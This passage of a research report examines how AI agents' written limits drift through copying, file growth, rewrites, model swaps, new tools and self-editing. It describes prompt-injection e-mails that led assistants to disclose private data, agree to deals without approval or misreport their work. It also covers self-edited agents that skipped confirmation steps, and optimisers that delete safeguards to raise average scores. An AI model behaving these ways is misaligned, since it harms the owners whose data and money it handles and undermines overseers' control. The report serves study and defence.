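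The practical loss matters more for an inherited limit, because without a name or a link, a team that wonders why a rule exists has nobody to ask and doesn't know where to look for corrections. GitHub's installation tool also records a skill's source in the header, so a team that tidies the header may delete that record along with the licence.

Keeping the original author's name on a modified copy can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues found a security-testing skill whose adopter had moved all 26 code blocks out of the main file and replaced the instructions with links to 24 smaller skills. The header still named the original author, who had not made these changes and may never have seen them.

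### What the counts can and cannot show about drift

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that adopters of public skills routinely remove the limits. More often, a copy stays the same while its source and surroundings change, which is a reason to check old rules against each new setting, even when nobody has edited them.

Counting edits doesn't show whether copies become safer or less safe, because it treats all rules alike. Suppose ten teams copy the refund agent. Three add a rule against using exclamation marks, and one removes the limit on using customers' messages. Tightening edits outnumber loosening ones three to one, but customers have less protection than before. An added rule may also achieve nothing, as the scanner results from Huang and colleagues suggest.

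The counts also leave out limits that a fork never received. Earlier versions of Superpowers could create a worktree without asking, but the agent now has to ask the user first, according to the release notes, *github obra/superpowers v5.1.0*. A fork from before that release lacks the new limit even if its owner never edited it, so it appears in these studies as an unchanged copy or not at all.

The largest uncertainty is whether business agents follow the same pattern. Both studies cover skills on public GitHub, mostly for programming, and Wu and colleagues could see only changes that people chose to publish. A company may review prompts more carefully than a hobbyist does, but it may also have stronger reasons to loosen their limits. In Voroshilov's simulation, for example, a manager kept pressing for more recipients.

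The most important factor may be who a looser rule harms. If kyrosle's agent skips a test and breaks something, kyrosle is probably the first to suffer, and can put the rule back. If the gift-shop agent uses private messages to choose customers for a discount, the harm falls on the customers while the shop gets the sales. People have more reason to keep useful rules that protect their own work than rules that protect somebody else, so the rates from public coding skills could understate how often businesses loosen limits that protect other people.

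## Why do old instructions pile up while their reasons are lost?

Teams that adopt a skill mostly leave its rules unchanged, and the teams that wrote the rules rarely delete any. Chakrabarti's explanation in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) is that adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it was written, and people lose that knowledge long before the instruction disappears. Chakrabarti calls the result "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones.

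An outdated limit can stay in an agent's inherited instructions because nobody dares to remove it. When the file becomes too long, somebody may replace the whole file and lose limits that still had a purpose.

### From a forgotten reason to a growing file

In Chakrabarti's model, the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for an instruction is e^(−ba), where a is the instruction's age in commits to its file and b is the rate of forgetting. Chakrabarti estimates b at 0.222 from the edit histories described below. At that rate, the chance halves every 3.1 commits and falls to about 11% after ten.

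A careful maintainer deletes an instruction only after recovering its reason and finding that the file no longer needs it. The deletion hazard, meaning the chance that somebody deletes a surviving instruction at a given commit, is therefore

h(a) = s × e^(−ba),

where s is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. (In general s can vary with age, but the fitted version uses a constant, 0.072.) The hazard is 5.8% at the first commit after the instruction went in and only 0.8% at the tenth.

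An instruction lasts only if no commit deletes it, so its chance of lasting is (1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.037), and so on. The chance of deletion shrinks so quickly with each commit that this product levels off at 0.745. By this estimate, maintainers never individually delete 74.5% of instructions.

If each commit adds A instructions, the file holds about A × 0.745 × t instructions after t commits, plus a few recent ones that people will later delete. At two instructions per commit, about 77 of the 100 added remain after 50 commits, and about 151 of 200 remain after 100. Even a low deletion rate would limit the file's size if the rate didn't fall as instructions aged. For example, if every instruction had a 5% chance of deletion at each commit, the file would stop growing at 40 instructions, because two deletions per commit would then balance the two additions.

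### Why not just test which rules are needed?

A team that doesn't know why a rule exists could remove it and see whether anything goes wrong, but this test can mislead because rules overlap. Suppose the refund agent's prompt had the rule "never settle a large claim alone" as well as the one about asking a supervisor above $200. Removing either might change nothing, because the other still works, while removing both would change what the agent does. To be certain of finding the smallest set of rules that works equally well, a team would have to test all 2^n combinations of n instructions. The median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations. Testing one per second would take more than 17,000 years. A model's answers also vary, so each combination would need more than one test.

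But a team rarely needs the smallest possible file. It can remove one instruction at a time, run its tests after each removal, and restore the instruction only if a test fails. This takes 39 rounds. It also handles the overlap between the supervisor rules, because the first is already gone when the team tests the second.

This method needs, for each rule, a test case in which that rule matters. If no test involves a stolen account, the takeover check will look unnecessary. For limits that guard against rare events, missing test cases are probably a bigger obstacle than the number of combinations. If the reason for a limit were recorded, the team would at least know which case to write.

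### What happened in 1,867 repositories

Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of context files in 1,867 public GitHub repositories. A program split each version of a file into individual instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its lifetime. The median increase was only about 19%, so a minority of fast-growing files must account for much of the average. Of the repositories with several versions, 26.6% lost instructions overall.

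People deleted old instructions less often than new ones, and e^(−ba) described the decline better than the four other curves Chakrabarti tried. The half-life of 3.1 commits comes entirely from these deletions. Nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered, so anything else that makes the hazard fall with age could produce the same number. Chakrabarti considers four rival explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
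|---|---|---|
| Requirements stop applying | People delete old instructions more often | They delete them less often |
| The project moves on to other concerns | The same, whoever is editing | Authors delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as others do |
| Weak instructions go early and good ones remain | The hazard falls, but along a different curve | That curve fits worse |
| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over a growing file | Total deletions stay flat as the file grows | Deletions rise, though more slowly than the file |

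The first two explanations predict the wrong direction. Spreading effort thinly probably contributes, but the hazard still falls with age after controlling for file size.

The third explanation is harder to dismiss. Its curve fits very badly under Chakrabarti's main method of combining repositories, but under a second method it explains 54% of the variation, compared with 66% for the forgetting curve. Chakrabarti also checked whether some files contain more fragile rules than others. Such differences between files accounted for only 4.8% of the decline, but the check doesn't cover differences between rules in the same file.

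The comparison of authors is the most direct evidence about memory, but it could also reflect politeness, since people may hesitate to delete a colleague's rule even when they know its purpose.

Files grow without limit under either explanation, but the two differ on whether a rule's age is evidence of its value. If people remove weak rules early, the old ones have mostly proved useful, whereas if people forget why rules were added, an old rule may have survived only because nobody knows what would happen without it.

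### Developers answer mistakes with new rules

For *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues surveyed 99 developers and studied rule files from 83 open-source projects. Of the developers, 77.8% said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, and 48.5% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. But only 32 of the 504 changes classified from the projects' histories were corrections. Cai and colleagues suspect this gap exists because errors are more memorable than routine updates. Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a rule, often a prohibition, while seven changed an existing rule and three deleted one. Only nine of the 504 changes pruned obsolete or redundant rules.

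Anthropic encourages Claude Code's users to add an instruction when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. It also recommends reviewing the instructions periodically and offers an audit command that looks for contradictions, missing files and instructions written for older models. The audit doesn't look for clear prohibitions that nobody can explain.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, classified 100 later commits to context files. Sixty-six added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and at most 19 deleted any. Single-line deletions came a median of 16.6 hours after the file's previous edit, compared with 54.5 hours for revisions. That fits the idea that people delete lines while they still remember why they were added, but the delay is measured from the last edit of any kind, so the deleted line may be much older. Chakrabarti took the list of repositories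 from this study, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

Commit messages often omit the reason for a change. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues, 2024) examined 931 commits that changed prompts inside programs. Only 204 messages mentioned the prompt change, and only 62 gave any specifics. The messages Wu and colleagues studied for edited skills were much more informative, perhaps because a skill has its own file, whereas most changes to embedded prompts accompanied a new feature.

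Company files may hardly grow. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in private repositories from 27 companies never changed after their first commit. People leave and forget the reasons for a file's instructions even when nobody edits it, but in Chakrabarti's model those reasons would not age, because it counts age in commits.

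Leftover instructions cause trouble. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file demanded one coding convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code followed the file while reporting the conflict.

Agents don't fix outdated instructions either. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real instructions that had become wrong and then survived 2, 13 and 4 further edits of their files. Agents that ran into the outdated paths worked around them, but none corrected the file. Correcting the line by hand worked better than deleting it, because some agents still guessed the old path when the line was missing.

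Deleting old instructions isn't always right, since many of the accumulated prohibitions may be worth keeping. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the most helpful rules were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code".

### When somebody replaces the whole file

In Chakrabarti's data, 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared (84,233) were lost in rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. People deleted only 40,355 instructions individually. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and the files then started growing again.

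This suggests that a safeguard is most likely to be lost when somebody replaces the whole file. This is an inference, because Chakrabarti didn't track safety rules separately. An instruction that has lasted ten commits has a less than 1% chance of being removed at each ordinary commit, while a rewrite removes most of the file's contents, and the person doing it is probably judging the file as a whole.

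The matching program can count an old limit as gone when a rewrite has only put it in very different words. People may also take special care to keep safety rules. Cai and colleagues found that developers rarely changed rules about security, with only 21 changes to 290 rules, but 13 of those changes were deletions. Cai and colleagues think developers gave up on vague rules such as "write secure code" and relied on scanning tools instead. With numbers this small, a single clean-up could also explain the pattern.

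Some rewrites remove rules that people want back. Of the instructions that were later added back, 60% had been cut in a rewrite. Rewrites account for about the same share of all disappearances, so this doesn't suggest that people are more careless when rewriting than when deleting a single instruction.

The pressure to rewrite instruction files will probably continue. Anthropic advises keeping a CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because agents follow longer files less reliably. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found oversized files in 42 of 100 popular projects and describes one project that cut its file from 598 lines to 149. Shortening a file may well improve how the agent works, but someone has to decide which instructions to drop when most of the reasons for them are lost.

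Language models can do even worse when they rewrite text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote an agent's accumulated notes after each task. In one step it cut them from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes. This is a single case, and the notes were advice on how to do tasks, not limits on what the agent could do. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which automatic summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set.

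### Do written reasons stop the growth?

If instructions pile up because their reasons are lost, writing the reasons down should prevent it. Chakrabarti tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as "use no commas". Chakrabarti hid the requirements and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, maintain a prompt meant to satisfy them.

In each round, another instance of the model did a task with the current prompt, and a program checked two of the hidden requirements. The maintainer received only vague complaints, for example that the response had the wrong number of sentences. It could then add or delete instructions. Each round had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds. In one version of the experiment, maintainers also attached a comment to each instruction. The comment recorded the failure that led to the instruction, a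 guess at the hidden requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. Later maintainers saw these comments, but the model doing the task did not.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the benchmark's own prompts (6.6 on average, compared with 2.2). Prompts with comments had 1.4% more.

The prompts with comments were the right length but still poor. They satisfied only 44.0% of the hidden requirements, the same as the prompts without comments, whereas the original instructions satisfied 85.6%. Comments kept the maintainers from piling up failed guesses but did not help them find more of the requirements.

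A shorter experiment, with 15 rounds on 64 tasks, compared what different maintainers could read. Here the excess is relative to the smallest set of instructions that Chakrabarti could verify:

| Comments the maintainer could read | Excess instructions |
|---|---|
| None, and it wrote none | 56.0% |
| None, although it wrote some | 35.9% |
| Comments from unrelated tasks | −0.2% |
| Comments from its own task | 12.7% |

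Comments from unrelated tasks shortened the prompts as much as relevant comments did, but the resulting prompts satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. Apparently any comments led the maintainer to delete more, but only relevant ones helped it choose what to delete. A short instruction file is therefore weak evidence that someone pruned it well.

When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the comments' fixed fields, 99.4% of the reduction disappeared. A more capable maintainer didn't solve the problem. Without comments, Claude Opus 5 produced prompts 6.7 times the reference size in 15 rounds, compared with 1.7 times for Haiku. Chakrabarti ran these two comparisons and the 51-round experiment only once each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

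The test closest to practice used 11 real context files. One model reconstructed the reason for each instruction from the project's history, and another then pruned the file. The second model removed 17.1% of the instructions when the reasons were included as comments and 6.0% when they weren't. On later tasks, agents followed 44.2% of the applicable instructions when they used the files pruned with comments, compared with 37.5% when they used the projects' own rewritten files. But the judges scored only instructions that the rewrites had kept, so the comparison can't show whether a deleted instruction was still needed.

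None of these experiments covers a rule that matters only once a year, because the checks came every round and a maintainer soon learned whether a deletion had done harm. Chakrabarti warns that automated pruning will remove some instructions that existed for real reasons, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding safety instructions from the pruning.

People can already leave such notes for each other as HTML comments in a CLAUDE.md. Claude Code strips these comments before the model reads the file, so they take up none of the model's context. But few people explain their rules anywhere in the file. Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's data contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Maintainers rewrote files 33% less often if the files had ever contained such a phrase, although this may be because careful teams are more likely to explain their rules and less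 likely to need a rewrite.

### When the next editor belongs to another team

Within a project, the next editor may remember the reason for an instruction or know whom to ask. A team that copies the file from another project usually can do neither. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 38.4% of developers said they copy rules from other projects or templates and modify them. In Chakrabarti's model, a team that did this would start with almost no chance of recovering a reason, so it would hardly ever delete individual inherited instructions, and the whole set would stay until somebody replaced the file.

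Real teams are probably less timid about deleting instructions. Authors deleted their own instructions only a third more often than other people did, so people evidently delete instructions they didn't write. Someone who never saw the failure that prompted an instruction may be less afraid of causing that failure again, which would fit the frequent removals that Gao and colleagues found in adapted copies.

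A team that adopts an agent can therefore keep an outdated rule, as the subscriptions team did with the $200 rule, or cut one that is still needed, as the gift-shop team did with the data rule. One more sentence might have prevented the second mistake: "Customers have not agreed to any other use of their messages; ask the privacy officer before removing this."

That reason wouldn't fit Chakrabarti's format, which starts from something that went wrong. The data rule comes from a duty to customers, and there may never have been a failure to record. A period without complaints wouldn't show that the rule is unnecessary either, because customers may never find out how a shop used their messages. Even when a rule did follow a failure, replaying the situation without the rule and seeing no failure is only partial evidence that a team can drop it.

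A written reason also lets the new team judge whether a rule applies to its own work. The payments team might have limited refunds because an older model kept misreading amounts, in which case a team with a newer model can check whether that still happens. But the payments team might have written the same rule because supervisors have to approve larger sums, and then changing the model makes no difference.

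## How much can one prompt edit or a new model change an agent's conduct?

An agent may stop following a limit even if the team keeps every limit it inherited and the reason for each. A written limit only makes an action less likely, and how much less depends on the other instructions, the model and the task. In one set of tests, adding a block of risky instructions raised violations from 15% to 39% of attack runs on one model but caused only one violation in 140 runs on another.

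### How two prompt changes altered Grok

In 2025, two prompt changes altered the conduct of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and xAI publicly explained both. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change. The change got around xAI's existing review process for prompt edits, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

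The July incident was closer to intent drift, because apparently nobody had decided on the new behaviour. An update to the code around Grok brought back discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that its engineers had experimented with the prompt and traced the behaviour to three lines. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

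xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to engage the user, and to go along with hateful views already in a thread. The lines don't permit hate speech, and a reviewer reading them one at a time might have taken them for advice on style.

This is xAI's account of its own failure, and outsiders had little to check it against. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about offending people didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

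### Two risky edits on three models

In *Safe Personal RSI*, the Kicker Research Team (2026) measured the effect of such instructions on Kicker, a personal health assistant, under controlled conditions. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here covers only changes to the assistant's prompt. The team wrote two deliberately risky edits. The "autonomy" edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf and to keep its reports of finished work short. The "stress" edit also pushed it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions.

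The edits were tested on 28 attack cases, each run five times. In each case the owner makes an ordinary request, and outside content, usually an e-mail, is meant to redirect the assistant. For example, one e-mail claims that the owner will be reimbursed only if the assistant forwards a summary of a clinic visit to an outside company. A run counted as a violation if the assistant disclosed private information, agreed to something without approval, misreported what it had done or treated a stranger's instructions as its owner's.

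| Model | Original prompt | Original plus a handwritten rule about authority | Autonomy edit | Stress edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 140 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 140 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 of 140 | 17 | 39 | 55 |

The accounts and messages were synthetic, and the assistant could save drafts but not send them. The edits were deliberately risky, so the figures don't estimate the effect of a typical edit. But they show that a test on one model can miss most of the harm an edit causes on another. A team that tried the stress edit only on GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen one violation and might have attributed it to chance.

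### Testing an edit before adopting it

Kicker's procedure for deciding whether to adopt an edit has five steps:

1. Run the current and the proposed instructions on 16 development cases, including variants in which the attacker adds urgency or claims authority.
2. Repeat the cases that failed, to see whether the failures recur.
3. Temporarily undo parts of the edit to find out which part is responsible.
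4. Try up to two repairs, either by adding a ready-made clause or by having a language model rewrite the responsible part.
5. Test the result again, and adopt it only if its worst category of violation stays within a 10% threshold and is no worse than under the current prompt, and if the assistant remains at least about as useful.

A confirmed failure in a case about unauthorised disclosure blocks adoption of a new prompt, even after a repair. If no version passes, the current prompt stays in use.

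The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 because of risk and eight because of usefulness. All 21 were attempts to adopt the same two edits on three models, so the count is weak evidence of how the procedure would treat other edits. On GPT-5.6 Sol, seven of the eight rejections were about usefulness, since the edits caused hardly any violations there. The procedure made the most difference on Qwen3-14B, where it rejected all eight attempts as too risky and so kept violations at 21 instead of 39 or 55. The one edit it accepted, the autonomy edit on GPT-5.6 Luna, had one violation in the final tests, compared with none for the original prompt.

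The usefulness score subtracts 0.05 whenever the assistant asks for confirmation, so if two versions are equally safe in the tests, it favours the one that asks less often. That is a drawback for limits like the refund agent's $200 rule. The score doesn't reward breaking a rule outright, because a run with a violation gets no credit for success.

All 20 attempts to repair an edit by adding a ready-made clause failed. During development on Qwen3-14B, the assistant committed violations in 30% of runs about prices and job offers with the original prompt, and in 82% with the autonomy edit. Undoing the edit reduced the rate to 34%, but keeping it and adding a clause reduced the rate only to 77%. These rates are approximate because the numbers of runs differed. Poorly matched clauses may partly explain the failures, because the program chose them by the label on each case and could respond to an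 unauthorised deal by adding a clause about privacy. Still, the result suggests that deleting a permissive instruction is safer than adding a warning after it.

Rewriting worked better. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a model-written repair of the stress edit reduced violations from nine of 84 attack runs to none. The assistant also completed its owner's task safely in all 87 runs, including three without an attack, compared with 78 before. But adding a handwritten rule about authority to the same edit gave the same results. The researchers had given the rewriting model general rules on authorisation, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have derived them from the failures. For a team that knows what its agent may not do, writing that down is the obvious first step.

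But the rule has to cover the actual risk. In a test with stronger attacks, Qwen3-14B had 56 violations in 84 runs with a rule against sharing passwords and verification codes, compared with 58 without it.

### What ordinary edits do

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied real revisions that maintainers had made to their skills. They wrote requests that called for a rule the maintainer had added, gave a model either the old or the new version of the skill, and checked whether its answer contained the command, file path or name that the rule required. Adding the rule raised average compliance across 16 open-weight models from about 25% to 66%. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 percentage points on each of eight models.

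A one-line rule can therefore change conduct a great deal, but about a third of answers failed the check even with the rule in place. The true failure rate is lower because the check wrongly failed some answers that followed the rule but used different wording. Revisions that changed only prose or examples moved compliance with the existing rules by just 1.7 points, and adding unrelated text had no detectable effect.

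The effect was smaller when models worked as agents on tasks with many steps. Four agents took the required action 16 to 36 points more often with the new version. When the agents had to decide whether to open the skill, as they do in real tools, they kept about half of that gain on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it, but the three open models kept only 38%. The refund agent's takeover check is in a skill, so it also depends on the agent opening the right file.

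These results probably apply more to working instructions than to limits. The rules in the experiment name a command, path or identifier, and the selection method discarded more prohibitions and permission rules than it kept. Also, nobody in the tests pressed the model to break a rule.

Teams also reorganise their instruction files, and McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether that matters. Claude Code had to begin every function it wrote or changed with a certain comment. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file around this rule:

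| What varied | Range tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule | Top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of instruction files | One to four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |
| Coding task | Five tasks | 45.1% to 84.4% |

McMillan found no statistically detectable effect from length, contradiction, position or number of files. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for the first two, but for position and number of files, McMillan could rule out only differences above about six points. The task mattered far more. The odds of compliance also fell during a session, by 5.6% on average for each additional function, although McMillan had not planned this analysis and the pattern varied between tasks.

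The null result on length is somewhat reassuring for teams whose instruction files keep growing, but very long instructions can still weaken the effect of a new rule. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of a new rule fell from 42 to 27 points when a skill filled three quarters of the text a model could take in. For a modern coding agent, that is far more than 500 lines.

Concluding that contradictions are harmless would be riskier, because McMillan's rule asked for a comment that took the agent almost no effort, and the contradicting rule was a preference about tidy code. Kicker's added clauses conflicted with an instruction to accept offers and an e-mail making one, and the agent mostly did not follow the clauses.

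A team that checks only whether its agent finishes tasks can miss a change in how the agent works. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents followed the instructions in context files well. The agents tested and explored more, which raised costs by over 20%, but their success rate did not change significantly.

### The same text on another model

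Replacing the model reconfigures an agent even if the prompt stays the same. With the original Kicker prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol had no violations in 140 attack runs and Qwen3-14B had 21. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen3-14B therefore added more violations than the autonomy edit did on Qwen3-14B, where it added 18. The handwritten rule about authority only reduced Qwen3-14B's violations from 21 to 17, a difference that chance could easily explain.

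In a separate comparison of four models with this prompt, *Safe Personal RSI* counted 13 violations in 141 attack runs for Qwen3-14B, three for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Twelve of Qwen's 13 violations rest on the judgement of an automated auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the four models compared. But Claude also returned 18 empty replies, all in attack cases, and completed 74.8% of all tasks safely, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that switched between these two models would change both how often its agent broke a limit and how often it completed tasks safely.

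A more capable model doesn't necessarily follow a given instruction more often. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 added McMillan's comment to 54.9% of functions, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% when it wrote code, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. It also responded to a quarter of its assignments with a question instead of code, and in an automated system with nobody to answer, that work would not get done.

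Some evidence also suggests that instructions carry over well between models. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same families and found no significant difference in how much they gained from an added rule. Their data make a difference of more than about eight points unlikely. The Kicker team took a repair written for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and used it unchanged on Qwen3-14B. Under the stronger attacks, violations fell from 58 to 15 of 84 runs, so the agent still broke a limit in 18% of them.

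One possible explanation for these differing findings is that models vary more in whether they keep to a limit when other input conflicts with it than in whether they can use a new instruction. None of the studies tests this directly. If it is right, a team that changes models should check that the agent still does its ordinary work and also repeat the tests that put it under pressure to break a rule, whether from a customer, a manager or an e-mail.

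A new model can also have habits that nobody put in its instructions. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked "What do you think?", searched for what the company or Elon Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompt to correct this, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

### Edits that no person wrote

Software can also rewrite an agent's instructions. An automatic prompt optimiser tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the ones that score best. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* that the usual methods aim for good average performance rather than explicit safety constraints.

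A prompt edit can raise an agent's average success rate while removing a safeguard. Suppose one refund claim in 1,000 comes from a stolen account, and the refund agent catches all of them. A prompt optimiser then deletes the instruction to check for stolen accounts. Success on ordinary claims rises by one percentage point, but the agent now approves every claim from a stolen account. The average success rate still rises by about 0.9 points (0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100), so the optimiser keeps the new prompt.

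Jawad and colleagues avoid this by treating the limit as a condition that a prompt has to meet. For models that screen out attacks, their method first finds the prompts whose rate of missed attacks stays below a chosen level, with a statistical guarantee, and then picks the one that lets the most harmless requests through. *POaaS* (2026), a prompt optimiser for small models, checks the text instead. Its cleaning step rejects any edit that removes an explicit constraint or adds new content, and keeps the original prompt if every candidate fails. The ban on new content matters because Kicker's risky edits added a block of text, which a check for missing constraints alone would not have caught.

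*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could revise their own standing instructions, their handling of memory, or their tools and skills after ordinary tasks. The study then stopped the editing and compared each agent with a copy that had never edited itself. Across three models, the self-edited agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unedited ones failed none.

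These numbers exaggerate the typical difference, because a program repeatedly rewrote the tests to find versions that the self-edited agent failed and the unedited one passed. Across all 3,435 of its attempts, the self-edited agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unedited agents failed 833 times (24%). In 242 of those attempts only the unedited agent failed, so self-editing sometimes helped.

Some of the edits eroded safeguards. An agent that had learned to be thorough or quick in one task took this as permission to skip confirmation or authorisation in another. New rules with phrases like "always" or "all future" often overrode safety text that was still at the top of the instructions. Edits to tools and skills led to the most failures (55.8% of the selected tests). One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

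The edits also raised the agents' completion rate on the selected test tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a team that judged the edits by completed tasks would probably have kept them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), warns against this reasoning under the heading "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". An edit's success in one task is evidence that it is useful there, but does not mean anyone has approved it for other tasks.

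When another team copies an agent that has edited itself, it also copies those edits and may mistake them for the original builder's decisions. Chen and colleagues found little research on how to repair the copies and later edits that descend from a bad edit, or on whether a repair lasts once an agent starts editing itself again.

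## What happens to old limits when an agent gains tools and permissions?

Connecting a new tool can undo one of an agent's limits, even if the team doesn't change its prompt or model. Suppose the refund agent's prompt also contained the rule "never e-mail customers", written when e-mail was its only way to reach them. The subscriptions team then adds a tool that posts messages to a customer's account page. The agent still obeys the rule as written, but it can now write to every customer.

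Some limits are never written down because the agent has no means of breaking them. "Summarise any document" is a harmless instruction for an agent that can only show its summary to the employee who asked. If the agent can also send messages outside the company, a stranger can hide an instruction to forward the customer list in a document. Comparing the old and new prompts would show no difference, because the original protection was the agent's inability to send messages.

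### Abilities that are dangerous only together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. A model receives its instructions and the content it works on as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish which parts come from its owner, so text in an e-mail or on a web page can redirect it. Willison named this attack prompt injection. Vendors usually fix such vulnerabilities in their own products, but they can't protect a user who combines tools from different sources.

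Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session, or else work under supervision. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's, since it covers changing anything as well as communicating. The examples in this table are Meta's:

| Agent | Reads untrusted content | Reaches private data or systems | Acts or communicates outward | What an injected instruction could achieve |
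|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research assistant | Yes | No | Yes | Send requests, with almost no private data to put in them |
| Travel assistant | Yes | Yes | Only after the user confirms | Propose a bad booking, which the user can refuse |
| Internal coding agent | No, a filter removes it | Yes | Yes | Nothing, if the filter works |
| E-mail assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send private mail to the attacker |

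One small change can make any of the first three agents like the fourth. Someone might log the research assistant into the company's files, turn off the travel assistant's confirmations, or let the coding agent read bug reports from the public.

The refund agent shows where the two tests differ. It reads messages that any customer can write, sees private order histories, and pays out money. Under Meta's test it needs supervision, which the original design requires only for refunds above $200. Under Willison's test it would be acceptable if it couldn't send information to anyone, but it fails because it has a tool for posting messages to customers.

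Neither test covers everything. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, includes cases where an agent combines harmless pieces of information into something sensitive, for example by linking a person's name, location and schedule from three separate sources. Meta also warns that its rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm an action without reading it.

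### How often do safe parts make an unsafe whole?

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two skills that each pass a check for forbidden capabilities fail it when combined. A program searched 1,520 skills from the registry ClawHub for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a network, and checked each skill for ten forbidden combinations of them. It found none in 651 of the skills. When the program added together the capabilities of every two of these 651 skills, 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs had a forbidden combination.

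Most of the program's matches were false alarms. A person checked 200 of them with help from two language models, and from those checks an estimated 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Because one pair of skills can match several combinations, at most about 6.8% of pairs were risky, though sampling error means this upper limit could be between 4% and 10%. The most common match, one skill that reads files and another that contacts a network, was a real risk in only two of the 20 cases checked. But a scanner that inspects one skill at a time would miss all the real risks.

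Having such a pair does not mean an agent will do harm with it. Wang and colleagues directly asked three Claude models to download a program and run it. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine. In tests of six models from other vendors, they kept the request fixed and varied the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with the suspicious pair.

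The pair did not make models more willing. The trials can't show whether it made them more able, because the Claude models already had a tool that runs any command and the other models had no working tools. In 27 further trials that hid the request in other content, no model acted on it.

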